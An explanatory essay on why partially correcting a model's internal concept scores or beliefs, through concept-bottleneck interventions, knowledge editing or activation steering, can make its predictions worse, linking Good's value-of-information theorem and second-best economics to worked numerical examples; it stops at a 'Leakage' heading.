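# When partially correcting a model's internal beliefs makes its behavior worse

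## What it means to correct part of a model's internal state

An AI model computes many intermediate values between its input and its output, and some of these represent things a person could check, such as whether the bird in a photograph has a red wing or which city a landmark is in. When such a value is wrong, someone with access to the model's internals can change it and let the model finish its computation from there. For example, a radiologist might correct a model that has mistaken a flaw in an x-ray for a bone spur, or a developer might replace an outdated fact. Sometimes the output gets worse even though the new value is true, when other values that the model uses alongside it are still wrong. Researchers have studied such edits in image classifiers and in language models, with different tools and largely separate vocabularies.

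### A classifier with named parts

The simplest case is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-named concepts and then predicts its answer from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one for bird photographs in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One network, g, takes the photograph x and produces a score for each concept, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak". A second network, f, predicts the species from those scores alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)). They resized a layer of an ordinary image network to have one neuron per concept, then added a training penalty that pushed each neuron's output toward the human label for its concept. The bird model used 112 concepts and chose among 200 species.

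The concept scores are intermediate variables, which the model computes from the input and uses in later steps to produce the output. The second network, f, is the readout. For the birds, it was a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each species, using learned weights. A list of named concepts rarely covers everything that separates 200 species, so many later designs add a residual, an unlabelled channel that carries information the named concepts leave out.

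Here, an internal representation counts as a belief if it tracks whether something is true and affects what the model does. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. The red-wing score meets it more or less by construction, because training ties the score to human labels and the species prediction depends on it. The fit can still be loose when the two halves of the model train together, because the scores can come to encode hints about the species beyond whether the concept is present, a problem known as leakage (Park, 2026, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*).

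Researchers look for belief-like states in a language model with a probe, a small separate model that reads the language model's activations (the numbers passing through its layers) and predicts whether a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle" is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling what a probe finds belief-like. It should be accurate on matters the model ought to know, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and in use, meaning that the model's output depends on it. Some probes that scored above 80% on common facts scored only 40% to 60% when the test included sentences containing "not", so they had presumably detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

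A model may also carry a representation without using it to reach its answer. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reports a test in which the experimenters injected altered beliefs into two models. One model's recommendations partly followed the new beliefs. For the other model, the new beliefs predicted whether its recommendations would change with an accuracy of only 0.52, close to chance.

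Even a belief that drives a model's behavior may do so only in some contexts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents describing a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. It is hard to say which response reflected the model's belief. Slocum and colleagues prefer to speak of belief depth, which they measure by how far an implanted fact reaches into related tasks, how well it survives challenge, and how closely its internal representation resembles that of genuine knowledge. "Correcting a belief" in a language model may therefore mean correcting it in some of the places where the model relies on it.

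### Four ways of editing

In the most direct edit, a person replaces a concept's predicted score with its true value and reruns the readout. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) show in *When Lower Harm Misleads* that, for a linear readout that works on probabilities, correcting concept j changes the output scores by (c_j − q_j)w_j, where q_j is the predicted probability, c_j the true value (0 or 1) and w_j the readout's weights for that concept. If the model gave "red wing" a probability of 0.2 and the wing is red, every species' score changes by 0.8 times its red-wing weight. The photograph, the weights, the other concept scores and any residual stay the same. The readout in the standard bird model of Koh and colleagues instead took raw scores, which have no natural "1" to write in, so they used the 95th percentile of each concept's score over the training pictures for "present" and the 5th for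 "absent".

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact, and the change persists after the run. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated one middle layer of a language model as a lookup table, in which a vector for the subject (the key) retrieves a vector for the information stored about it (the value). To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, they computed its key k\*, searched for a value v\* that made the model answer "Paris", and changed the layer's weight matrix W to a new matrix Ŵ. They chose Ŵ to minimize ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*, where K and V hold the keys and values already in the table. The solution adds to W a matrix of rank one, which is a single column multiplied by a single row. All other weights stay fixed, and the minimization limits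 the disturbance to other stored facts. Presumably these include some that should change too, such as the list of landmarks in Seattle. Experimenters often implant false facts because the model cannot have learned them already, but the method works the same way for true ones. Fine-tuning is a blunter method that trains the model on new text without these restrictions on how the weights change.

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights or input. Researchers record activations at one layer on examples that show some behavior and on examples that lack it, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction v. This method is usually called *difference in means*, according to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026). On later runs, they replace the activation h with h + αv, and every later layer recomputes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering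 Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts that earlier work has tied to such directions. Researchers must choose the layer and the direction, and *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes that good choices differ between architectures. They also choose α, which sets how far to push the model toward a concept such as truthfulness, but the method gives no correct value to aim for.

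An interchange intervention replaces part of a model's internal state with the value that part had in another run. The experimenter runs the model on the photograph it misreads, called the base, and on a second photograph with a clearly red wing, called the source. The experimenter then copies the part of the internal state that carries wing color from the source run into the base run. The base input and the weights stay fixed, and the model recomputes whatever comes after the copied part.

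It is hard to know which part of the state carries wing color. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a network with two hidden units that answers whether two inputs are both true. It adds the units, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive, and it is always correct. On the input (false, true), the units hold −0.34 and 0.94. If the first unit represented the first input, copying its value from a run on (true, true) would change the answer to "true". But the copied value is 0.60, so the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer stays "false". This happens because each unit holds a mixture of the two inputs. Rotating the pair by 20 degrees gives each input its own dimension, and the same swap then works. Someone who edits "the neuron for" a concept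 may therefore be editing parts of several concepts.

### Observing a variable and setting it

Suppose red wings and hooked beaks seldom appear together in a collection of bird pictures. A birdwatcher who sees a red wing then has some reason to doubt that the beak is hooked. But overwriting the model's red-wing score doesn't change its hooked-beak score.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in the textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions*, distinguish observing a variable's value from setting it. Ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so high sales today are a reason to expect more crime. Shutting every ice cream shop would not reduce crime, because it sets sales to zero regardless of the weather. The chapter uses P(Y = y | X = x) for the probability that Y equals y among cases where X happens to be x, and P(Y = y | do(X = x)) for that probability when someone makes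 X equal x. Setting a variable still changes whatever is causally downstream of it. In the bird classifier, setting the wing score changes the species prediction but not the beak score, because the network computes both concept scores in parallel from the photograph.

A correction mixes the two operations. The person *observes* that the wing is red, which is evidence about the beak, but then *sets* a score in the model, which drops that evidence. Park makes the same point using probability. The standard model treats concepts as independent given the image, so correcting one concept doesn't change its distribution over the others, although in real birds a black crown usually comes with a black throat. In his example, three out of four people with earrings wear a necklace, compared with one out of four people without earrings. A model that conditioned on the earrings would raise its estimate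 for the necklace.

Koh and colleagues stress that these corrections change the model's internal state, not the world. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, inducing swelling in a patient's knee would not give the patient arthritis, but writing the true value for swelling into the model can still improve its arthritis grade.

### Risk, harm, and how much gets corrected

Let S be the set of concepts that a person corrects. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the risk R(S) as the model's average task loss when the concepts in S take their true values and everything else, the residual included, stays as the model computed it. With no correction the risk is R(∅). The harm of correcting S is the difference,

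harm(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

and the correction is harmful if this comes out above zero.

This example uses two photographs and invented numbers, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right species. Correcting "red wing" lowers that probability from 0.60 to 0.45 on the first photograph, so the loss rises by 0.29. On the second, the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.60, so the loss falls by 0.69. The average loss falls from 0.86 to 0.65. The harm is −0.20, so the correction is safe by the definition, even though it made one of the two predictions worse.

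For this reason, Lai and colleagues average the rises in loss separately from the falls. They call the average rise harm and the average fall useful gain, so corrected risk equals uncorrected risk plus harm minus useful gain. In the example, that is 0.86 + 0.14 − 0.35 = 0.65. Their harm figure counts only the rises, while that of Verghese and colleagues subtracts the falls. Both measure change from the model's own uncorrected loss, so a model that begins with poor predictions has less room to get worse, and a low harm figure alone does not show how good the corrected predictions are.

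A correction is full when S contains every labelled concept and partial when S contains only some of them. Whether a correction counts as full therefore depends on which concepts were labelled. If nobody labelled tail shape, the model may still represent it incorrectly after a full correction. For this reason, Verghese and colleagues treat full correction with an incomplete concept list as a special case of partial correction.

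In practice, most corrections are partial. The bird collection has 312 yes-or-no concepts per image, more than someone who wants help identifying a bird will check. Even with only six fields for a radiologist to review, the breast-ultrasound models that Lai and colleagues studied allow 62 partial corrections and one full one. With 50 concepts there are 2^50 possible sets, more than a quadrillion, so Verghese and colleagues sampled 512 orders in which a person might work through the list. Nobody has such a list for a language model, or the true values to go with it, so every edit to a language model is partial.

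There are three views on what to expect from such an edit. The first is that replacing a false value with a true one provides better information, which should lead to better answers. The second is that a true value doesn't guarantee a better answer, because the readout may have learned to work with the model's own scores, including their errors, and one error may have been cancelling another. The third is that the outcome depends on how developers build the model, since they can train it on partly corrected states or, as in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), have each correction update related concepts.

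## The view that accurate information should help

On the first view, a correction is free evidence, and free evidence should not make a decision worse. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this for an ideal decision-maker in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less, if both follow correctly from the evidence behind them. Someone betting on a horse, for example, would surely rather know everything relevant to the race than only that the champion jockey is riding it. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had left another among his unpublished notes.

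### Free information and the ideal decider

Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, uses the example of checking a weather forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella. Let P(H_i) be the probability that a person gives to each hypothesis H_i about the weather, and let u_ij be the payoff of act j (taking the umbrella, or leaving it) if H_i is true. The person can first look at a free forecast, whose possible results are E_1, E_2 and so on. Define

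f(j, k) = Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij,

which is what act j contributes to the expected payoff through the cases where forecast k appears. Someone who doesn't look has to pick one act for all of those cases, and can expect at best max_j Σ_k f(j, k). Someone who looks can pick a different act for each forecast, and can expect Σ_k max_j f(j, k). For each forecast, the best act does at least as well as any act fixed in advance, so

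Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k).

The two sides are equal only when a single act is best whatever the forecast turns out to be.

The proof assumes that the person conditions on what they learn, replacing P(H_i) with P(H_i | E_k) after seeing forecast k, and then re-optimizes by choosing the best act under the new probabilities. Failing to re-optimize is harmless if the person ignores the forecast and keeps their original plan, since they are no worse off than before. But they can end up worse off if they respond to true information in the wrong way.

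The theorem concerns expected payoffs, so true information can still lead to a worse result on a particular occasion. A bettor who learns that the champion jockey is riding Eclipse may raise the stake and then lose more when Eclipse comes fourth. The expectation is also calculated from the person's own probabilities, which might be badly wrong. Hosiasson partly dealt with this second problem. In Torsell's reconstruction of one of her arguments, a better-informed bettor's realized gains over many bets are at least as large as a less-informed bettor's if the probabilities match the actual frequencies of events. This version is closer to what matters for an AI model, because researchers average its losses over real cases.

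Good compared looking with not looking, but Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, had already developed a way to compare any two sources of information. The test is whether someone with the first source could imitate the second by adding random noise. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved in general that the first source passes this test exactly when it is at least as useful in every decision problem. A photograph plus the true wing color passes against the photograph alone, because anyone who has both can ignore the wing color. Partial correction therefore never harms an ideal decider on average, whether it supplies a first true concept value or adds a second.

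### From the ideal decider to a trained model

When someone corrects a concept, a trained readout still applies the weights it already has, which may be a poor guide to what the corrected values imply. Lai and colleagues derive an identity that measures how much this matters when the task loss is the negative log probability of the correct label.

Let p0(y | x) be the model's prediction before the correction and q(y | x, c_S) its prediction after someone sets the concepts in S to their true values c_S. Let p(y | x) and p(y | x, c_S) be the corresponding ideal predictions, which give each label its true probability. Useful gain minus harm is the average fall in loss, or the average of log q − log p0. Adding and subtracting the logarithms of the two ideal predictions gives

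log q − log p0 = log [p(y | x, c_S) / p(y | x)] + log [p(y | x) / p0(y | x)] − log [p(y | x, c_S) / q(y | x, c_S)].

Averaging each term over all cases then gives

gain − harm = I(Y; C_S | X) + K0 − K1.

Here I(Y; C_S | X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the corrected concepts tell an ideal predictor about the label when it already has the input. K0 is the model's average extra loss before the correction, relative to the ideal prediction, and K1 is its average extra loss afterwards. Both are averages of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. None of these quantities can be negative, so a correction hurts on average only when K1 exceeds K0 + I. For an ideal decider, K0 and K1 are both zero and the net gain is I. This result is Good's theorem for the logarithmic loss.

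I is zero when the input already determines the concept. If a photograph plainly shows a red wing, an ideal observer learns nothing from being told that the wing is red. A real model may have misread the photograph, and correcting that mistake can still help, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect a gain. In this case, the correction helps only if K1 is smaller than K0, meaning that the model ends up closer to the ideal prediction than it began.

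Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that a bird belongs to one of two species, and that wing color indicates the correct species 90% of the time. The readout relies too heavily on wing color and assigns 99% probability to whichever species the corrected color suggests. In one set of photographs, the wing is hidden and the two species are equally likely, but the model gives the first species 70% before the correction. In another set, the wing is visibly red, so the ideal prediction is 90% for the red-winged species, but the model partly misreads the wing and gives that species 75% before the correction.

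| Photographs | I | K0 | K1 | Gain − harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing hidden | 0.368 | 0.087 | 0.144 | 0.311 |
| Wing visible | 0 | 0.072 | 0.144 | −0.072 |

The readout makes the same error after the correction in both rows. The new information easily outweighs that error when the wing is hidden, but when the wing is visible, the correction makes the predictions worse on average, even though it does not move the model's leading answer further from the truth.

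Even an ideal correction raises the loss in some cases. With the wing hidden, an ideal model would move from 50% to 90% for the species that the wing suggests, but one bird in ten would belong to the other species. Averaged over all birds, the harm from those cases is 0.161, and the useful gain from the rest is 0.529. Lai and colleagues show that if a model starts from the same predictions and does less harm than the ideal model, its useful gain must also be smaller, by at least the same amount. A defender of the first view can therefore accept that individual corrections backfire, because some harm occurs even when a model uses evidence well.

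The theorem is about adding information, but overwriting a concept score also deletes the old score. If the old score carried leaked hints about the species, the readout loses them, and the loss appears in K1. The view therefore depends on the empirical assumption that trained models usually respond to true values well enough to keep K1 small.

### Corrections to x-ray and bird classifiers

Early evidence for this view came from Koh and colleagues, who tested corrections on knee x-rays and images of birds. Their x-ray model predicted ten clinical concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space, and used them to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The researchers corrected the concepts in a fixed order they had chosen using separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten reduced the typical error (the root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

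How much a correction helped depended on how the readout had learned. In what the researchers called an independent model, the readout trained on the true concept values. In a sequential model, it trained on the values that the concept network predicted, mistakes included. In a joint model, both networks trained together, with a weight λ that set how much concept accuracy counted relative to accuracy on the final task. Without corrections, the independent x-ray model was slightly worse than the other two, with an error of 0.435 against 0.418. Once all ten concepts had their true values, it was the best. This is roughly what the identity would lead one to expect, since a readout that has practiced on true values should have a small K1 when it receives them, at some cost in K0. (Grading uses squared error, for which an identity of the same form holds, with squared distances from the ideal prediction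 in place of the two divergences.)

When Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 in the joint x-ray model, replacing the predicted concepts with true ones slightly increased the error. Training had put so much weight on the final grade that the concept scores no longer matched the concepts well. Replacing such a score with the true value for "bone spur" is a bit like entering a correct length in the wrong units. They also found that corrections helped less when the readout was a single linear layer than when it was a small three-layer network, even though the two kinds of model were about equally accurate before correction. They had no explanation for this difference.

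For birds, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in groups, so that one answer about wing color would settle "red wing", "black wing" and all the other wing colors. They chose the groups in random order, and accuracy rose little until they had corrected several. The independent model again gained the most, and the joint model did not improve. They suspected this was because they had corrected concepts by roughly setting raw scores high or low, so they trained another joint model whose readout took probabilities, where the correct value is 0 or 1. Corrections worked better in that model, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the first joint model.

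The bird results probably overstate how much corrections help in general. The original concept labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the label that most photographs of that species had. A "true" concept value in this dataset therefore describes the species, and learning it rules out every species with a different value. They also assumed that the person correcting the model never makes a mistake, and acknowledged that both choices made the results optimistic.

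A defender of the first view can point out that the joint x-ray model failed because its scores no longer represented the named concepts. By the definition of belief used here, editing such a score doesn't correct a belief about bone spurs. That seems right, but it makes the view harder to apply, because someone has to check what a score represents before relying on a correction.

### Steering language models toward the truth

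Researchers can look for accurate information that a language model holds but does not use, even though they cannot directly set a value marked "true" inside it. Li, Patel and colleagues did this in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model, to tell true answers from false ones. The probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own written answers. At least on these questions, the model's internal state distinguished truth from falsehood much better than its output did.

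To narrow the gap, they chose the 48 attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) from which a probe could best read truthfulness. For each head, they subtracted the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones, then shifted the head's activation in that direction every time the model produced a word. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, it rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

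The result depended on the direction of the push. In a comparison that used more of the questions for training, pushing along the truthful direction gave 42.3%, while pushing along a random one gave 31.2%. Li and colleagues also applied the directions they had found on TruthfulQA, without retuning, to three other question sets. Multiple-choice accuracy rose on each, for example from 46.6% to 51.3% on real Google search queries.

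The gains had limits. Putting a few sample questions with true answers into LLaMA's prompt scored 49.5%, better than steering alone. Steering hardly changed how often LLaMA rated a true answer as more probable than the false ones on TruthfulQA (25.7% before and 25.9% after). Steering too strongly made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but not very useful. With Vicuna, another descendant of LLaMA, truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only to 74.0%, which implies that the share of informative answers fell.

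This is good evidence that accurate information inside a model can have too little influence on its answers. As evidence about *correction* it is more indirect, because the researchers pushed the model in the same direction on every question and never told it anything about the earth's shape or any other particular matter. (Later studies have also found many cases where steering fails or has side effects.)

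A closer match is a model's belief about whether its own answer is correct, which Yang and Jia (2025) studied in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* They asked models to name people such as a politician born in New York City. One wrong answer was Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. They kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately about the person's birthplace and profession, so it had the knowledge to catch the mistake. They then let the model continue from its answer to see whether it would retract the answer. Llama 3.1 8B retracted only 26% of them.

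Probes suggested that this happened because the model often represented its answer as right when it gave it, even though it held facts that showed otherwise. Yang and Jia trained the probes on unrelated trivia and science questions to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, then applied them to the activations just after the model had named someone. The probes were not very good at predicting whether the answer was correct, but were much better at predicting whether the model would retract it.

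The researchers then changed that representation by subtracting the difference in means between correct and incorrect trivia answers at the last token of the model's answer, leaving all later tokens alone. Llama retracted 93% of its wrong answers. Adding the same vector instead, to strengthen the belief that the answer was correct, lowered the retraction rate to below 1%.

The edit also made the model retract right answers. Yang and Jia report that the share of retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 52%. On their evenly balanced test set, this works out to retracting about 87% of the right answers, compared with about 3% before. But this doesn't count against the view that accurate information should help, because subtracting the vector makes the model represent its answer as wrong, which corrects its belief only if the answer is wrong and otherwise introduces an error. The behavior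 followed the belief in both cases. In practice, though, someone would need to know which answers were wrong before using the edit.

Accurate information had a good chance of helping here, because the model's related facts were already right and only its assessment of its own answer conflicted with them. The edit also gave the model a chance to use those facts. Llama originally stopped right after the name in 74% of cases, but after the edit it almost never did. It tended to add details such as the person's birthplace, which could expose the mistake.

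The effect also appeared in arithmetic, though less clearly. Yang and Jia collected 188 school math problems that Llama had got wrong and located the first wrong token in each solution. In one problem, a file download has to start again from the beginning after an interruption, but the model wrote that only 60% was left to download. When steered toward "this is incorrect" around that token, it correctly restarted the whole download. This steering produced the right final answer in 38% of the problems. Steering the opposite way also corrected 18%, so nearly half of the improvement could have come from merely disturbing the calculation, and perhaps 20 percentage points from the content of the belief.

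Yang and Jia also fine-tuned Llama to follow each answer with a statement saying whether it was correct. The fine-tuned model retracted 85% of its wrong answers and, by the same calculation as before, about 24% of its right ones. The original probes, applied to this model without retraining, matched factual correctness more closely. Fine-tuning had made the model's beliefs about its own answers more accurate for both right and wrong answers, and its retractions were much more selective than under steering.

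## The view that a partial correction carries no guarantee

The second view starts from the fact that a trained readout, unlike Good's ideal decider, doesn't re-optimize after a correction. It holds that when several things are wrong, correcting one may make the result better or worse, and knowing that the new value is true isn't enough to tell which. Economists worked out a version of this claim for taxes and tariffs in the 1950s.

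### One fault among several

In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for perfect efficiency, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. It is therefore unsound to advise a government to meet as many of the conditions as it can.

Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, analyzes an economy with three goods, here called bread, beer and cheese, that people value equally. Bread is untaxed, beer carries a 10% tax that nobody can remove, and the government can set the tax on cheese. An ideal economy would have no cheese tax. With the beer tax in place, though, the best cheese tax is 4.6%. Abolishing a cheese tax of up to 9.6% makes people worse off, because they then buy too much cheese and too little beer, while abolishing a higher one makes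 them better off. If the beer tax is 100%, that threshold rises to 61%.

The problem arises because the goods affect one another. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), Lipsey accepts that the problem disappears between parts of an economy that don't influence each other, but adds that he knows of few such cases, if any. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related point about ideals in general. If each good feature adds its own value, and more of it is always better, then the achievable situation closest to the ideal is plausibly also the best one.

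Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, lists some signs that second-best problems will appear. Two things may work only in combination, like a car and fuel, substitute for each other, like a car and a spare car, or spoil each other, like drinking and driving. Daoust warns that the original theorem concerns continuous quantities under a constraint, and that many problems about belief don't have that form. A model with yes-or-no concepts doesn't quite fit that form either, so the theorem can't simply be carried over, but it does give a reason to look at how the model's intermediate variables interact.

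Besharov (2004), in *Second-Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, applied the same reasoning to people. A person might overestimate what hard work will achieve and also tend to procrastinate. Overconfidence raises the person's effort and procrastination lowers it, so together they may leave the person working about the right amount. Correcting only the overconfidence would leave nothing to offset the procrastination.

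Two of Besharov's other conclusions apply to AI models. The first is that if an adviser knows about only some of a person's biases, correcting all the known ones can still help or hurt. Likewise, correcting every concept on an incomplete list can make a model's behavior better or worse. The second is that when several biases affect one choice, many combinations of them can produce the right choice. By the same reasoning, a model's accurate output is weak evidence that its intermediate variables are accurate.

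In his 2009 essay *Incremental Progress and the Valley*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that the optimality theorems of probability and decision theory apply to perfect reasoners, and that no theorem guarantees that an imperfect reasoner will perform better with each step toward perfection. The essay offers no proof or data, but it identifies the guarantee that is missing when someone uses Good's theorem to defend a correction to a trained model. Yudkowsky adds that steps away from the ideal carry no guarantee either, and that arguments against taking a step usually consider that step alone. Someone who keeps going may end up better off than at the start, even if the early steps hurt.

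In a passage that Besharov quotes, Lipsey and Lancaster denied that meeting more of the ideal conditions "is necessarily, or is even likely to be" better. This means we can't presume that a partial improvement will help. But we can't presume it will do harm either, since none of these writers showed that partial improvements usually do.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to restore the favorable presumption in 1977. He assumed that welfare falls increasingly fast as a policy moves away from its best setting, and concluded that someone who doesn't know the best setting should follow the ideal rule. Lipsey replied that this assumption favors leaving every policy as it is, because a small step in the wrong direction loses more welfare than an equal step in the right direction gains. The assumption also can't hold everywhere, because no tax on peanuts, however large, could reduce a whole country's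 welfare to zero. Without it, Lipsey concluded, there is no general presumption for any particular policy, including doing nothing. Whether a partial correction helps depends on the details of the case, and for a simple readout those details fit into one formula.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose that a model grades arthritis as w1·c1 + w2·c2, where c1 is its score for bone spurs and c2 is its score for narrowing of the joint space. Suppose also that the grade would be exactly right if both scores were. The errors in the two scores average zero, have standard deviations s1 and s2, and have correlation r. The average squared error in the grade is then

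w1²s1² + w2²s2² + 2r·w1·w2·s1·s2.

Correcting the spur score removes every term that contains s1 and leaves w2²s2². The harm is the second quantity minus the first:

harm = −w1²s1² − 2r·w1·w2·s1·s2.

If both weights are positive, dividing through by w1·s1 shows that the harm is above zero exactly when

r < −w1s1 / (2w2s2).

The products w1s1 and w2s2 are the typical sizes of the errors that each score contributes to the grade. In the first row of the table below, the weights and standard deviations are all one and the correlation is −0.8. The model's average squared error is 0.4 before any correction. Correcting only one score raises it to 1.0, and correcting both reduces it to zero.

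| w1s1 (spurs) | w2s2 (narrowing) | r | No correction | Spurs corrected | Narrowing corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 |

In the third row, a mild negative correlation is enough to make fixing the small spur error slightly harmful, while fixing the large narrowing error removes nearly all the loss. More generally, correcting whichever score contributes more error can hurt on average only if r is below −0.5. If that score contributes at least twice as much error as the other, correcting it can't hurt on average, because r would have to be below −1, which is impossible. This favors correcting the largest errors first, if someone knows which they are.

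As before, some individual cases go against the average. If the errors are normally distributed, correcting the spur score in the second row makes about 35% of the grades worse, even though the errors are unrelated and the average loss halves. In the first row, the same correction makes about 65% of the grades worse and improves the rest.

The example also shows why entering the true value can be a mistake. If the narrowing score for an x-ray is too low by one and the two scores have equal weights, the grade is right only if the spur score is too high by one. That spur score is the counterpart of the 4.6% cheese tax, which is the best setting given that something else is wrong.

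Good's theorem still holds, because an ideal decider would keep the old spur score and compare it with the true value to find the spur error. In the first row, multiplying that error by −0.8 gives the best linear estimate of the narrowing error. Subtracting this estimate reduces the average squared error to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, slightly below the original 0.4. The readout can't make this adjustment because it receives only the new value.

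Errors could cancel like this when a model has to divide one patch of evidence between two findings, so that whatever it wrongly attributes to spurs it fails to attribute to narrowing. If the readout's weights have opposite signs, the errors cancel when they are *positively* correlated, as they might be if a dim x-ray raised both scores. Joint training could also favor cancellation, because the task loss depends only on the combined error, and errors that offset each other add less to it than errors of the same size that don't. Besharov suggests something similar about people, that a biased system may still produce good decisions if there is selection for them.

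The formula extends to any number of concepts. Let A be the error that the corrected scores contribute to the grade, and let B be the error from everything else, including concepts that nobody labelled. The harm is minus the average of A², minus twice the average of A·B. A correction therefore hurts on average when the average of A·B is below minus half the average of A². Someone with enough labelled cases can estimate both averages before correcting anything. The algebra doesn't show how often trained models meet this condition.

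### A readout that uses one variable to decode another

Cancellation can only expose an existing error, but Verghese and colleagues constructed a case where a correction creates a new one. They used it to show that two proposed conditions for harmless leakage, sufficiency and localisation, don't rule out harm.

As an illustration, let C be 1 if an x-ray shows a bone spur and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be 1 if the x-ray shows some other finding that nobody labelled and 0 if it doesn't. C and U are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The outcome is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. If b is 3, the possible outcomes are 0, 1, 3 and 4.

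The model's spur score, Ĉ, is wrong with probability p. The model also has a residual, Z, which carries information about U in an indirect form:

Z = Ĉ XOR U.

XOR means "exclusive or". It gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match, so Z holds only whether the unlabelled finding differs from the model's spur score. The readout recovers U by combining the two again, because Ĉ XOR Z always equals U, whether or not Ĉ is correct. Its prediction is

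f(Ĉ, Z) = Ĉ + b(Ĉ XOR Z) = Ĉ + bU.

The prediction therefore always gets the unlabelled finding right. It is off by one when the spur score is wrong, so its average squared error is p.

Someone then replaces Ĉ with the true value C and leaves Z alone. If the spur score was already right, nothing changes. If it was wrong, Z still holds a comparison with the old score, but the readout combines it with the new score, so C XOR Z equals 1 − U instead of U. The spur part of the prediction is now right, but the part that depends on U is off by b.

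The table follows an x-ray that shows both findings, where the model has missed the spur and b is 3.

| | Spur score | Z | Recovered U | Prediction | True outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Averaged over all x-rays, the loss goes from p to b²p, so the harm is (b² − 1)p. With p = 0.1 and b = 3, the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

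Poor training of the readout does not explain why the correction increases error. The readout above rounds its predictions to possible outcomes. Verghese and colleagues also consider the readout that exactly minimizes squared error given the uncorrected score and residual. Correction raises its error from 0.09 to 0.91, slightly worse than the rounding readout. The correction also doesn't put the model in an unusual state, since all four combinations of score and residual are equally common on ordinary inputs.

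Suppose a second model's residual equals U and its readout computes Ĉ + bZ. It makes the same prediction as the first model on every x-ray, with the same loss of 0.1, but correcting its spur score reduces the loss to zero. No test of their ordinary predictions could distinguish the two models, and the usual training loss doesn't favor either one. Whether a correction helps depends on how the model encodes information.

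The theorem that Verghese and colleagues draw from this construction is that the harm can be arbitrarily large. That is true, but only because b can be arbitrarily large, which stretches the scale of the outcome. The variance of Y is (1 + b²)/4, and this is also the loss from always guessing the average. Dividing the harm by it gives

4p(b² − 1)/(b² + 1),

which stays below 4p however large b becomes. In the example, the harm is 0.8 and the variance is 2.5, so the harm is 32% of the variance. If the spur score were wrong only 1% of the time, the harm could never reach 4%. Their proof makes the sufficiency condition hold ever more closely by making p smaller, so relative to the scale of the outcome, the harm shrinks as well.

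The choice of loss also matters. Accuracy shows no harm here, because the correction changes only predictions that were already wrong, and the model gives exactly the right outcome 90% of the time both before and after. If a model's concept score is always 0 or 1, correcting it changes the output only where the score was wrong, so accuracy can't fall by more than p. This bound doesn't hold for scores between 0 and 1, because replacing 0.8 with 1 changes the readout's input even when the model was right about the concept.

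The construction proves that a true correction can corrupt information the model had represented correctly. It isn't evidence that real networks learn this exact code, and a linear readout couldn't compute XOR anyway. But a trained model can come to depend on its own scores in less contrived ways.

### Leakage

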